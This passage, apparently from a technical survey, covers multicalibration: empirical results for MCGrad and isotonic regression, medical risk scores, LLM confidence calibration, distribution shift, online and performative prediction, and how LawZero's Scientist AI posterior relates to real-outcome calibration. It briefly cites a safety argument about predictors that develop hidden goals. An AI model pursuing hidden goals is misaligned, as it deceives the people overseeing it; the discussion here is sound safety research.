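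Hansen and colleagues also found the multicalibration algorithms hard to tune, because the best settings varied by dataset and model, and many gave no improvement. They therefore recommend trying isotonic regression first and checking whether the worst-group error is already acceptable.

### Boosting without a list of groups

Tax and colleagues dispute part of this. Their method, MCGrad, refits with the previous prediction as an extra feature. It uses gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees. The user chooses the other features but doesn't define any groups. A tree that splits on "specialist question" and then on "prediction below 2%" isolates a group within a range of predictions and stores the correction for those cases.

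MCGrad stops when another round would raise the log loss on validation data. If the first round doesn't help, it returns the original model. On several large datasets it ran for 20 rounds or more. With only one round, the group error more than doubled on six of 11 datasets.

At Meta, MCGrad produces over a million predictions per second. On one of the company's platforms, Tax and colleagues ran A/B tests, which compare two versions of a model on live traffic, for 27 models that already used Platt scaling, a common recalibration method that fits an S-shaped curve to the scores. The MCGrad version did significantly better for 24 of the 27 and replaced the old version in all 24 cases. On a second platform, MCGrad improved log loss for 88.7% of 120 models and expected calibration error (ECE) for 86%. But ECE rose by at least 7.6% for the worst-affected tenth of these models, and by at least 26%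 for the worst-affected tenth in a later round of tests on 65 models. Tax and colleagues inspected a sample of the models that got worse in the first round and blamed most of these failures on engineers' mistakes in specifying the training and test data.

These production figures measure overall performance, not errors within groups. They show that the loss of many deployed models could still be reduced, so the theorem of Błasiok and colleagues does not guarantee that those models were multicalibrated.

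The evidence comes from tests on 11 public tables, with logistic regression as the starting model. Over a large, automatically generated collection of groups, MCGrad cut the group error by 56.1% on average and isotonic regression cut it by 9.6%. On the groups that Hansen and colleagues handpicked, MCGrad cut it by 54% and isotonic regression by 16%. Tax and colleagues conclude that isotonic regression is not a good substitute for multicalibration, and that multicalibration need not reduce accuracy.

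Part of the disagreement may come from how the two teams measure error. Tax and colleagues divide each group's error by its standard error, so their measure reflects the strength of the evidence for a bias as well as its size. In a large enough dataset, there can be strong statistical evidence for a bias that is too small to matter by Hansen and colleagues' measure. Tax and colleagues' largest tables have 3.2 million cases and the medical survey has 11,079, so a bias of a given size would score roughly 17 times as high on the largest tables. On the survey, they found little evidence of miscalibration, and MCGrad reduced the error by only 2.8%.

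*Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (Jin, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of groups but fits all the corrections in one step. Each tree makes up to two splits, for instance one on the original prediction and one on group membership. The paper proves that if a second fit would lower the squared loss by at most ε, the multicalibration error is at most √ε, plus an allowance for rounding. In predicting whether people earn more than $50,000, a second fit lowered the loss by about 0.0001, which suggests an error of around 0.01.

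In their experiments, post-processing reduced worst-group error from 0.291 to 0.089 for a classifier of skin lesions and from 0.119 to 0.025 for a classifier of toxic comments. They conclude that minimizing loss often isn't enough to make a model multicalibrated. But the skin-lesion network was far from the lowest possible loss before post-processing, which reduced its squared loss by about a third, from 0.226 to 0.148. This is evidence that ordinary training can stop well short of the minimum, and it doesn't conflict with a theorem about networks that come close to it. The experiments also didn't include ordinary recalibration methods, so they don't show how much of the improvement required knowing the groups.

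The results on tabular data are weak evidence in the other direction, because there may have been too little held-out data to find the networks' remaining errors. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon show that algorithms like MCGrad don't avoid this problem. These algorithms don't need enough cases in every bin in every round, but their trees must be flexible enough to isolate narrow ranges of predictions, and more flexible learners need more data. Post-processing is worthwhile only if training on part of the data and using the rest to correct the predictor works better than training on all of it.

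### Telling bias from noise

Suppose a predictor correctly assigns a 1% risk of harm to a group of 100 queries. On average, one query in the group leads to harm, but in about one such group in 1,900, six or more will by chance. An auditor who checks 1,000 separate groups like this has about a 40% chance of finding at least one with six or more harms, even though the predictor is correct. That group would look as dangerous as the specialist queries, whose real risk is 5.5%.

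The same problem affects the figures for the medical survey. A group with 0.5% of its 11,079 people has only 55 members. If 17% of them are expected to have the outcome, the observed rate will typically differ from 17% by about five percentage points. Chance could therefore explain much of a worst-group error of 0.086.

*Measuring multi-calibration* limits this problem with its signal-to-noise weighting. To avoid bins, it sorts the cases in a group by prediction, adds up the residuals, and finds the range of predictions with the largest total error in either direction. Dividing that total by the number of cases gives the Kuiper statistic. The method can also generate groups by repeatedly splitting the data at the median of a randomly chosen feature.

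In one example, a model predicted which California households own a tablet computer. Isotonic regression reduced the overall calibration error from 0.057 to 0.004, about what a perfectly calibrated model would show by chance. The weighted group measure fell from 0.057 to 0.017, which is still about six standard errors. That is too large to explain by chance even across 1,000 groups, so real group errors remained. Without the weights, the measure rose from 0.41 to 0.53 because tiny groups with extreme results determined its value.

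The weighting makes serious errors in small groups harder to notice. The constant 1% predictor's bias on 10,000 specialist queries is about 45 standard errors. The same bias on 100 queries would be only 4.5 standard errors, and the auditor would need more data to be sure it was real.

### Risk scores in medicine

In one of the largest applications, Barda and colleagues recalibrated two established risk scores on the records of an Israeli health provider. The data covered 1,021,041 patients for the Pooled Cohort Equations, which estimate the risk of heart disease and stroke, and 1,116,324 for FRAX, which estimates the risk of bone fractures. According to *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, they defined groups by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history, with at least 5,000 patients in each. They then tested the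 result on the 30% of patients whose records the algorithm had not used.

Recalibration made the ratio of predicted to observed cases more consistent across groups, reducing its variance by 98.8% for the heart score and 95.7% for FRAX. Afterward, the ratio for the middle 60% of groups was between 0.97 and 1.07 for the heart score and between 0.95 and 1.03 for FRAX. The scores still ranked patients by risk as well as before.

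These ratios compare group averages, so they test for multiaccuracy and not full multicalibration. Other researchers had developed both scores on different populations, so large initial errors were to be expected. The results are therefore weak evidence about a model trained to low loss on the population it serves. All the test patients came from the same provider. *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models* (Kapash, Barda and colleagues, 2025) later examined what happens when the data change.

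*Effect of competing mortality risks on predictive performance* tested QFracture, another fracture score, on patients in the UK. It found that the score ranks the whole population very well, probably because age strongly predicts fractures. But the score is poorly calibrated for older people and people with several illnesses, who are most at risk. It also underestimates risk in general, most likely because its developers used records that missed some fractures. Patching can't correct this underestimation, because an auditor with the same records would find that the low predictions match the recorded outcomes.

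### Confidence in a language model's answers

The largest models in Hansen and colleagues' study had about 90 million parameters. In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) tested four language models with up to 13 billion parameters on six sets of questions. They asked each model whether an answer was true and used the probability it gave to "True", relative to "False", as the initial confidence score. They then formed groups in two ways, by clustering similar questions and by having the model answer yes-or-no questions about each question, such as whether it involves mathematics.

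On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the initial confidence scores were far from the actual accuracy. The table shows the typical gap in three subjects, calculated as the square root of the mean squared gap that Detommaso and colleagues report.

| Subject | Initial score | Ordinary recalibration | Multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 36 points | 10 points | 9 points |
| Ethics | 42 points | 15 points | 14 points |
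| Security | 39 points | 19 points | 15 points |

The ordinary method fits one S-shaped curve to all the questions. Across MMLU, with groups formed by clustering, it reduced squared loss by about 97% as much as multicalibration did. Most of the initial error was therefore common to all subjects. The standard audit-and-patch algorithm did worse than the single curve because it overfitted small bins. The better results come from a modified version that patches wide ranges of predictions, such as everything above 60%, and stops early.

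*Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* (Valentin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that flags unreliable answers by scoring each answer, multicalibrating the score and applying a threshold. No single scoring method was best on every dataset, so the system combines several.

For the strongest commercial models, researchers often have to rely on the confidence a model states in words. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026), a preregistered study, found that this confidence exceeds accuracy on average. *ConfidenceBench* covers four kinds of question: spatial reasoning, high-precision mathematics, word lookup and questions with unknowable answers. The best models had a squared loss of 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had 0.367. Guessing among four options with 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875. But an overall score doesn't show which kind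 of question a model gets wrong.

### Kinds of question

Calibration by subject can hide large errors. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, studied Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before it answers. After multicalibration by topic, confidence seemed well calibrated on computer-security questions: among answers with a confidence of 70–80%, the average confidence was 76.1% and the accuracy was 74.7%. Fedorova and colleagues then split these answers according to whether the reasoning included several plausible answers. Accuracy was only 50.0% when it did and 90.6% when it didn't, although the average confidence was about 76% in both cases.

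Another language model labeled the reasoning by answering questions about it, such as whether it expresses uncertainty or revises an earlier claim. Adding groups based on these labels reduced squared loss by a further 4.5% to 15.0% on four sets of questions, while calibration by topic stayed similar. Groups based on reasoning alone also gave better calibration across topics than ordinary recalibration, even though the algorithm never saw the topics. The method only requires some feature of the written reasoning to be related to the errors, so the reasoning need not be a faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

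Calibration also varies with the number of correct answers a question has. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, tested models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters on 12,000 factual questions. Questions with more correct answers were easier, but the models' estimated confidence on them was lower. Methods that estimate confidence from agreement between responses fail on these questions, because a model asked to name a French city may give a different correct answer each time. Testing semantic calibration only on questions with a single answer would not have revealed this problem. Adding up the confidence over several likely responses largely fixed it.

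Neither property appears in the tables that Hansen and colleagues used. Their groups depend on attributes such as age and sex, which are usually columns in the data. A network can easily learn to correct a bias that depends on a column, and the theorem on loss minimization is most plausible for groups this simple to identify. Hansen and colleagues also chose their groups because errors there would be unfair, not because they expected more of them. Good results on such groups don't show that a world model is calibrated on questions with several defensible answers, or on requests that only a specialist would recognize as dangerous.

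The outcomes in the benchmarks are also common, occurring in 12% to 75% of cases in the 11 tables that Tax and colleagues tested. Even the constant 1% predictor would do well by the standards of these tests, because its worst-group error is about 0.045, almost the same as DistilBERT's after multicalibration.

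## Do the guarantees survive new populations, sequences and feedback?

Most of the guarantees so far assume that new cases come from the same population as the predictor's data. In use, the mix of cases may differ, risks may change over time, or outcomes may depend on the predictions. Researchers have extended multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability to all three situations, but each extension requires something more from the user.

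### A different mix of cases

Suppose the operator's service becomes popular with laboratories, and specialist queries rise from a tenth of the traffic to half, while the risk for each type of query stays the same. The next 100,000 queries lead to 3,000 harms, of which 2,750 come from specialist queries. The constant 1% predictor, which was perfectly calibrated on the old mix, still predicts 1,000 harms. A predictor that assigns 0.5% to routine queries and 5.5% to specialist ones correctly predicts 3,000.

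Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, showed that this works for any change of mix that the auditors can express. Let w(x) be the number of times more common a case x is in the new population than in the old one. Here w is 5 for specialist queries and 5/9 for routine ones. If the true probability p*(x) is the same in both populations, we can compute the new average bias by reweighting the old cases:

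E_new[y − f(x)] = E_old[w(x) · (y − f(x))].

Let W be the largest weight. The function w(x)/W lies between 0 and 1, so it can serve as an auditor. If the class contains it, multiaccuracy with tolerance γ gives

|E_new[y − f(x)]| ≤ W · γ.

Nobody needs to know w in advance, as long as the class contains it. With W = 5 and γ = 0.001, the average prediction on the new mix can be wrong by at most 0.5 percentage points, or 500 harms in 100,000 queries. In the audit-and-patch example that stopped at this tolerance, the predictions of about 4.6% and 0.55% would imply about 2,560 harms on the new mix, 440 too few.

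The bound weakens as the shift grows. If a type of query grows from 0.1% to 10% of the traffic, its weight is 100, so the tolerance must be 100 times smaller than the error the operator will accept. If a type never appeared in the old data, the argument doesn't apply.

Statisticians usually handle such shifts with propensity scoring, which estimates the weights from unlabeled cases in both populations and then reweights the labeled ones. They must repeat this for every new population. With a multiaccurate predictor, they only need to average its predictions over unlabeled cases from the new population. Kim and colleagues compared the methods by using one US health survey to estimate 15-year mortality among the adults in another. Mortality was 27.7% in the first survey and 17.6% in the second.

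| Method | Error for all adults (percentage points) | Error for ages 18–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Use the first survey's average | 10.10 | 1.57 |
| Propensity scoring | 2.37 | 0.00 |
| Random forest | 1.11 | 6.03 |
| Random forest, patched for multiaccuracy | 0.52 | 1.76 |

For all adults, an ordinary random forest removed most of the error, and patching halved what remained. Patching mattered more for young adults, whose actual mortality was only 2.2%. For this group, the forest's estimate was almost four times too high, and the patched estimate was still more than 75% too high.

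### Choosing auditors for an unknown shift

The guarantee depends on whether the auditors can express the weights. The predictor we considered earlier gives 1% to short specialist queries and 10% to long ones, although all of them carry a 5.5% risk. It is multiaccurate for specialist and non-specialist queries, so its average stays correct if specialist queries become more common. But if new users send only short queries, its average for specialist queries falls to 1% while their actual risk is still 5.5%.

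Kim and colleagues saw this in a second experiment, which estimated voting rates from online interviews under artificially exaggerated shifts. A predictor patched with linear auditors stayed accurate. A predictor patched with decision trees was accurate when a tree generated the shift, but made considerable errors when a logistic model generated it.

In 2026, Ye and Li extended the theory by bounding the extra error in terms of the distance between the true weights and the closest weights the auditors can express. They also show how to carry over calibration as well as averages, for which the class must contain the product w(x) · c(x, f(x)) for every auditor c that the user wants to rely on in the new population. In their simulations, tree auditors greatly reduced bias under nonlinear shifts, while constant and linear auditors helped little. Ye and Li suggest trees as a safer default when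 the user knows little about the shift, but the voting experiment shows that trees can fail too.

*HappyMap* (2023) extends the same reweighting to measures of uncertainty in unseen populations, and *Multi-CATE* (2024) extends it to treatment effects.

None of this helps if the link between x and y changes. Suppose a newly published technique doubles the risk of specialist queries from 5.5% to 11%. Predictions of 5.5% are then too low whatever the mix of cases, and reweighting the old outcomes cannot reveal the error. The link can also change because of something the records omit, such as who sends a query. If the senders of a particular text come to include more poisoners and fewer toxicologists, the text becomes riskier even though each kind of sender behaves as before.

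### Cases that arrive in sequence

If the true probabilities change, a forecaster can learn from outcomes as they arrive. In online multicalibration, each round t begins with a case xₜ. The forecaster chooses a probability distribution over predictions, an adversary chooses the outcome yₜ, and only then does the forecaster draw the prediction pₜ. The adversary may know the forecaster's method and everything that has happened so far, but not the result of the draw. The error for a group g after T rounds is

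Err(g) = Σᵥ | Σ g(xₜ, pₜ) · (pₜ − yₜ) |,

where the inner sum covers the rounds with prediction v. The multicalibration error is the largest Err(g) for any group in the collection. Divided by T, it is the quantity that γ limits in a fixed population.

A forecaster who doesn't randomize can't keep this error low. The adversary can choose outcome 1 whenever the prediction is below 50% and outcome 0 otherwise. Every prediction is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points, and the errors at each predicted value all have the same sign.

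Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Online Multivalid Learning*, show in three steps how randomization solves the problem:

1. Keep a running total of the bias for each combination of group and predicted value, and combine the totals into a single penalty that is large if any of them is large.
2. Suppose the forecaster knew the probability with which the adversary would choose outcome 1. Predicting that probability, rounded slightly, would barely raise the expected penalty.
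3. By the minimax theorem of game theory, the forecaster can do equally well without this knowledge by randomizing. Some distribution over predictions therefore keeps the expected increase small whatever the adversary does.

The forecaster can choose at random between two neighboring values, such as 40% and 41%. If past predictions were too low at one value and too high at the other, an outcome of 1 increases the accumulated error at the first and reduces it at the second. The right odds make these effects cancel on average, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing either outcome.

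With this method, the average error for the worst combination of group and value is about √(log|G|/T), where |G| is the number of groups and T is the number of cases. Suppose each group is defined by choosing four of 100 yes-or-no attributes and a value for each, which gives 63 million groups. The error is then about 0.004 after a million cases, ignoring constants. But the forecaster has to update the totals for every group that contains the current case, which here means 3.9 million groups.

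Sometimes the groups are uncertain. *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* (Dai, Haghtalab and Zhao, 2024) treats the groups as clusters that the forecaster must infer, and assumes that cases come from a fixed population. Its method makes predictions that work for every plausible clustering at once, which gives a better rate than finding the clusters first.

### What many groups cost online

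When the error adds up the bias at every predicted value, as Err(g) does, the best known methods reach a total of about T^(2/3). We can see why by imagining a forecaster who knows each true probability and rounds it to one of m values. Rounding contributes at most about T/m to the error, and chance contributes about √(mT), because the number of positive outcomes at each value differs from its expectation by roughly the square root of the number of cases there. For a million cases and m = 100, both terms are 10,000, which equals T^(2/3), or 0.01 per case.

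*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that no method can improve on this rate in general, even with only three groups. In its example, the forecaster sees the true probability in each round, and these probabilities cycle through a grid between 1/4 and 3/4. If she reports them honestly, chance errors accumulate at every value. Plain calibration would let her offset some of these errors. For example, if the event has happened too often when she predicted 40%, she could predict 40% in a few rounds where the true probability is 39%. The three groups prevent this. The first contains the rounds where she predicts well above the true probability, the second those where she predicts well below it, and the third all the rest. If she misreports the probabilities, she builds up a one-sided error in one of the first two groups, and if she reports them honestly, the chance errors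 remain in the third.

Plain calibration is easier, because a 2025 algorithm achieves a total error of T^(2/3 − ε) for some small positive ε. This ε is so small that the known methods for the two problems hardly differ in practice. The real gap between the best rates could be much larger, because the best known lower bound for plain calibration is about T^0.544.

The difference also depends on the groups. In the proof, membership in the three groups depends on the prediction. If there are a fixed number k of groups and membership depends only on the case, the forecaster can run a separate calibrated method for each of the 2^k combinations and achieve the same rate as for plain calibration. With about (log T)³ such groups, the T^(2/3) lower bound holds again. If the number of groups grows with T, but more slowly than this, the best rate is unknown.

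Multicalibration with an error of γ per case takes about 1/γ³ cases against an adversary, the same as in a fixed population apart from logarithmic factors. Plain calibration at γ = 0.01 takes about 10,000 cases in a fixed population, but nearly a million against an adversary with the known online methods.

Predictions can be badly off for a period even when the average error over the whole sequence is low. If the average error over a million cases is 0.01, all of it could fall within 100,000 consecutive cases, whose predictions would then be off by ten percentage points on average. The operator can limit this by including the date in each record and treating recent periods as groups, though short periods need a smaller tolerance.

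*Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Garg, Jung and colleagues, 2023) extends omniprediction to sequences, so that each user's average loss approaches that of the best benchmark rule for her. For linear benchmark rules and convex losses that don't change too fast, the gap after T cases shrinks like T^(−1/8). Ignoring constants, a gap of 0.1 then takes about 100 million cases. For a finite list of yes-or-no rules, the gap shrinks like T^(−1/2), so the same gap takes about 100 cases if we also ignore the length of the list, but the method has to go through the whole list. Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim later came close to this faster rate for richer classes.

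### Predictions that change the outcome

Suppose students have a 40% chance of graduating without help and an 80% chance with it, and their school helps everyone whose predicted chance is below 50%. At a prediction of 40%, the school helps and 80% graduate. A predictor retrained on these outcomes predicts 80%, so the school stops helping and 40% graduate. No prediction can be correct here. The best is exactly 50%, which leads to no help and is ten percentage points too high. Randomizing the prediction doesn't help, because the school sees the drawn prediction before it acts, whereas the adversary in the online game has to choose before the draw.

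Research on performative prediction, which began in 2020, studies predictions that influence what they predict. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) uses school warnings like these to distinguish forecasting outcomes from steering them. Accuracy alone can be a poor goal. Suppose another school gives extra help only to students it expects to succeed. Predictions of a 40% and an 80% graduation rate are then both self-fulfilling, and so perfectly calibrated, but twice as many students graduate under the second. Retraining would keep whichever prediction the school started with.

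The operator could repeat the first school's cycle. Suppose she sends specialist queries to expert reviewers, who reduce the risk of harm from 5.5% to 0.5%. A model retrained on the new outcomes would predict a low risk for these queries. If she then stopped the reviews, there would be 500 more harms per 10,000 specialist queries. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) notes that such naive updating can make models worse, especially in health care, and proposes using intervention testing to detect the problem.

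Kim and Perdomo solve this by predicting the outcome separately for each possible action. The true probability becomes p*(x, a), the chance that y = 1 for case x if the decision-maker takes action a. For the student, the correct predictions are 80% with help and 40% without, and they stay correct whatever the school decides. A user who wants more graduates can choose the action with the higher probability, and one who must also pay for the help can factor in its cost.

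Learning p* exactly may be impossible, so Kim and Perdomo ask for indistinguishability instead. For each loss in a chosen family, the average loss with simulated outcomes must be close to the average loss with real ones, both for the benchmark rules and for the rule that the predictor recommends. Each rule's average loss reflects the outcomes that its own actions cause. By the same argument as for ordinary omniprediction, the recommended rule is then nearly as good as any benchmark rule. The same predictor can serve users with opposite aims.

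For example, suppose there are two equally common types of student and two support programs. A student graduates with probability 80% in the program that suits her type and 20% in the other. Under random assignment, half of each type graduate, and so do half of the students in each program. Logistic regression on type and program, without an interaction term, therefore predicts 50% for everyone. If the benchmark class includes the rule "give each type its suitable program", the test finds that the graduation rate under this rule is 50% in simulation but 80% in reality, and patching corrects the gap.

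Kim and Perdomo's tests require records in which chance determined the action. Otherwise, the students who received help may differ from the rest in ways that the data don't show. Schools can sometimes assign help at random, but an operator could hardly release dangerous answers at random. In 2022, Kim and Perdomo left open the problem of learning from ordinary records.

They also assume that actions don't change which cases arrive, so the guarantee doesn't cover people who reword their queries to get a better score. It can cover changes in the mix of cases that the actions don't cause, if the designer multiplies the losses by the same weights w(x) as before. The size of the predictor then grows with the square of the largest weight.

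### What the user has to supply

| What changes | What the guarantee assumes | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of cases | The true probability for each case stays the same | Auditors that can express the likely shifts, and past examples of every type of case |
| Cases and risks over time | The outcome doesn't depend on the random draw of the prediction | The outcome of each case, soon after the prediction |
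| Outcomes, in response to actions | The probability for each case and action stays the same, and actions don't affect which cases arrive | Randomized records, or another reliable model of what each action does |

An operator who knows that specialist traffic will grow can prepare by choosing a suitable auditor, but she has less control over how quickly outcomes arrive. If a harm takes six months to come to light, an online method makes six months of predictions before it can use that outcome to adjust.

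## Is a world model that matches its Bayesian posterior calibrated in these senses?

A world model can match its Bayesian posterior exactly and still fail multicalibration. The posterior follows from a prior and data, and it can be badly wrong about a group of cases if either is poor. This distinction matters for Scientist AI, a world model proposed by LawZero, a nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls a model "calibrated" if it is faithful to its posterior, which is a different standard from agreement with real outcomes.

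### The Scientist AI predictor

The central component is a predictor Q, which takes a statement y and a context x and returns a probability Q(y | x) that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, Q gives a probability of 0.05 that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. The paper sets out requirements for such a predictor but doesn't present a trained one.

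A model trained on text may be calibrated about people's opinions instead of the facts. To address this, the design uses software to sort the records before training. The software treats measurements, program outputs and proven results as facts, and stores nearly everything else as a "communication act", a record that a certain source made a certain claim. A page by the Flat Earth Society is then evidence only that the society published it, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether what the page says is true.

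The training target is the posterior Pₙ, obtained by conditioning a prior P₀ on a dataset Dₙ of n records. P₀ is a probability distribution over possible causal models of the world and favors models with short descriptions. Training minimizes a loss that is zero only if the predictor Q equals Pₙ on every query. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest, by which they mean "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". Its answers depend on the prior, the model class and the data, not on the effects those answers would have. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that Pₙ can be mistaken.

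P* denotes the unknown distribution that generates the real world, the counterpart of the true probability p*(x). Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability compare predictions with outcomes, which come from P*. If we simulated the outcomes from Pₙ instead, a predictor equal to Pₙ would pass every test. With real outcomes, it is guaranteed to pass only if Pₙ is close enough to P*.

### Epistemic caution

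Training will not reach Pₙ exactly, so Bengio and colleagues also define a property for imperfect predictors, called epistemic caution. Choose a level ρ between 0 and 1. The predictor fails on a query if

Q < ρ/2 while Pₙ > ρ, or Q > 1 − ρ/2 while Pₙ < 1 − ρ.

With ρ = 0.1, the predictor fails on a query if it gives a probability below 5% where the posterior gives more than 10%, or above 95% where the posterior gives less than 90%. The predictor is epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the share of deployment queries on which it fails shrinks to zero as training continues.

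An underestimate fails at some level ρ exactly when Pₙ is more than twice Q. If Pₙ gives a specialist query a 5.5% risk of harm, a prediction of 1% fails for any ρ between 2% and 5.5%, but a prediction of 3% never fails. Overestimates can fail only if Q is above 50%, and a predictor that always returns 50% is perfectly cautious.

The proof that the Scientist AI predictor has this property is very short. Wherever the predictor fails, Q and Pₙ differ by more than ρ/2. Bengio and colleagues assume that Q converges to Pₙ on the queries that arrive after deployment, so the share of queries where they differ this much shrinks to zero. The result therefore follows almost directly from the assumption, which already rules out a Q that matches Pₙ in training but not in use.

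| | Multicalibration | Epistemic caution |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of comparison | Real outcomes | The posterior Pₙ |
| Errors that count | Average bias in either direction, at any predicted value | Probabilities much closer to 0 or 1 than Pₙ is |
| Where they count | In every chosen group | On single queries, without groups |
| Population | The one that supplied the data | Queries that arrive after deployment |
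| When it holds | After a finite number of patches | In the limit of unlimited training, if Q converges to Pₙ |
| How to check it | Audit with outcomes | Compute Pₙ, which is usually intractable |

The convergence assumption is stronger than epistemic caution, and it does imply something about groups. Suppose Q is within δ of Pₙ on all but a share η of queries. If an auditor c gives each case the same weight in both averages, then

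|E[c · (y − Q)]| ≤ |E[c · (y − Pₙ)]| + δ + η.

With δ = η = 0.001, the approximation adds at most 0.002, which amounts to at most two percentage points of bias in a group with a tenth of the cases. The bound doesn't protect a group smaller than η, because Q could be completely wrong on all of it. Bengio and colleagues accept that overconfident answers to rare queries can remain after any finite amount of training. The other term on the right is the posterior's own error, and further training on the same data cannot reduce it.

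### A correct posterior that is wrong about a group

Suppose again that specialist queries make up a tenth of the traffic and carry a 5.5% risk of harm. Each row of the table describes a predictor that matches its posterior exactly.

| What is poor | Prior and records | Posterior risk for a specialist query |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | A prior worth 200 specialist queries with one harm, then 200 records with 11 harms | 3% |
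| Prior | Every query has the same unknown risk; 100,000 records with 1,000 harms | 1% |
| Quality of data | Each type has its own risk; unlimited records, but four fifths of the harms are missing | 1.1% |

All three predictors are honest in the paper's sense and perfectly cautious. But if specialist queries are one of the groups, all three fail multicalibration at γ = 0.001, because specialist queries are a tenth of the cases and the predictors' biases on them are 2.5 to 4.5 percentage points.

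The second row is the constant 1% predictor, which is the correct posterior for someone who assumes that all queries carry the same risk. The Scientist AI prior is much broader. Bengio and colleagues require that at least one causal model in the class be exactly right and that every model start with a positive probability. Enough informative data should then correct the error, but the amount needed can be large. Suppose a model with two separate risks takes 100 more bits to describe than the constant model, which makes it 2¹⁰⁰ times less probable at the start. Each record shifts the odds in its favor by about 0.009 bits on average, so it needs about 11,000 records to catch up. Until then, the correct posterior gives nearly every query a risk of about 1%.

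In the third row, more data makes the posterior more confident without making it more accurate. Sorting the records would help somewhat, because the dataset would then show that nobody reported a harm, not that no harm occurred. But a 5.5% risk with a fifth of the harms reported would produce the same records as a 1.1% risk with all of them reported, so the posterior would depend on the prior's assumptions about reporting. Bengio and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that the dataset eventually reveal as much about the true causal model as all observable facts would. An operator can't assume that a dataset meets this requirement, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether a real one would contain enough information for Pₙ to recognize the relevant hazards.

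The paper's safety theorem doesn't cover these errors either. It limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, but it defines danger by the probability of harm under Pₙ, so it doesn't rule out mistakes in Pₙ itself. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, says that the argument is about predictors that develop hidden goals and doesn't by itself cover one-off honest mistakes. An audit against real outcomes could find many of the errors that the theorem doesn't cover, although in the third row it would need a source that includes the missing harms.

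### The Bayesian who is certain of being calibrated

A classical theorem in Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) seems to give a stronger guarantee. It concerns a coherent forecaster, meaning one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability. She starts with a single distribution over all possible weather, and each evening she announces the probability of rain the next day given everything she has learned so far. A critic may select test days by any rule, but must decide whether to include each day before its outcome. Dawid proved that the forecaster must be certain that, if the critic selects infinitely many days, the gap between her average forecast and the frequency of rain on those days will shrink to zero.

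This resembles multicalibration, with the critic's rules as the groups. Given the past, the forecaster expects each residual to be zero on average, so the proof concludes that the average over many rounds approaches zero. But these expectations come from her own distribution, so the theorem shows that she should expect to be calibrated in the long run, without guaranteeing that she will be.

Dawid saw the result as a problem for the Bayesian view of rationality. Suppose it has rained on only 20% of the many days for which the forecaster announced 30%. Lowering her next 30% forecast to 20% seems sensible, but she already knew those results when she arrived at 30%, so the change would be incoherent. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, yet a coherent forecaster must give probability zero to being miscalibrated. Dawid concluded that a forecaster should treat her own distribution as tentatively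 as users treat a statistical system for medical diagnosis, which they modify or discard when it is clearly miscalibrated.

In a comment printed with Dawid's article, Joseph Kadane replied that coherence was never meant to guarantee accuracy. Someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no even-numbered day is coherent, but will soon be wrong. Kadane also doubted that anyone could have the complete distribution the theorem assumes, because it would have to specify a response to every possible future discovery. Anyone who had one would already have decided how to respond to a run of bad forecasts, and so would have no reason to change the distribution afterward.

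Dawid had left open whether some prior might be immune to miscalibration. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none is. The proof uses weather that depends on the forecast. If the forecast v is 50% or less, the true chance of rain is 50 percentage points higher. If v is above 50%, the true chance is 100% − v, so every forecast is wrong, whatever prior it came from.

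Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013) argues that calibration failure is the normal case in a topological sense. In a game that illustrates this, two players take turns extending a record of snowy and snowless days, each adding as many days as they like. Whatever the first player does, the second can ruin the forecaster's calibration by making it snow exactly when the forecast is below 50%, and continuing until the average error is large. This works even if the critic checks only two groups, the days with forecasts below 50% and the rest. Belot concludes that coherent forecasters must be certain that they will be calibrated, even though they are calibrated on only a small minority of possible sequences.

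But "typical" in this sense doesn't mean "likely". The second player could also add ever longer runs of heads and tails to a record of coin tosses, so the share of heads in a typical sequence never converges. We don't usually take that as a reason to distrust the law of large numbers. Belot's result shows that the forecaster's certainty depends on her prior, but not how often real forecasters fail.

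Another response is to redefine calibration. *The calibration question* (1984) rejects long-run frequencies as irrelevant to the probability of any particular event. It treats calibration as a property of a person's whole body of opinion and finds that every coherent opinion is then well calibrated. The Scientist AI paper uses the word similarly. Both uses have the drawback that the constant 1% predictor counts as calibrated if it follows from the prior and the data.

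Dawid's article also shows that if the prior covers a family of models that includes the true process, and the data can identify that process, the forecasts will almost certainly be calibrated in reality. Bengio and colleagues' requirements for the prior and the dataset resemble these conditions. However, Dawid's forecaster learns each outcome before she makes the next forecast, whereas the Scientist AI predictor stays fixed between training runs. The predictor can use new outcomes in that period only if the operator includes them in a query's context x.

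### Recalibration and the ban on rewarding consequences

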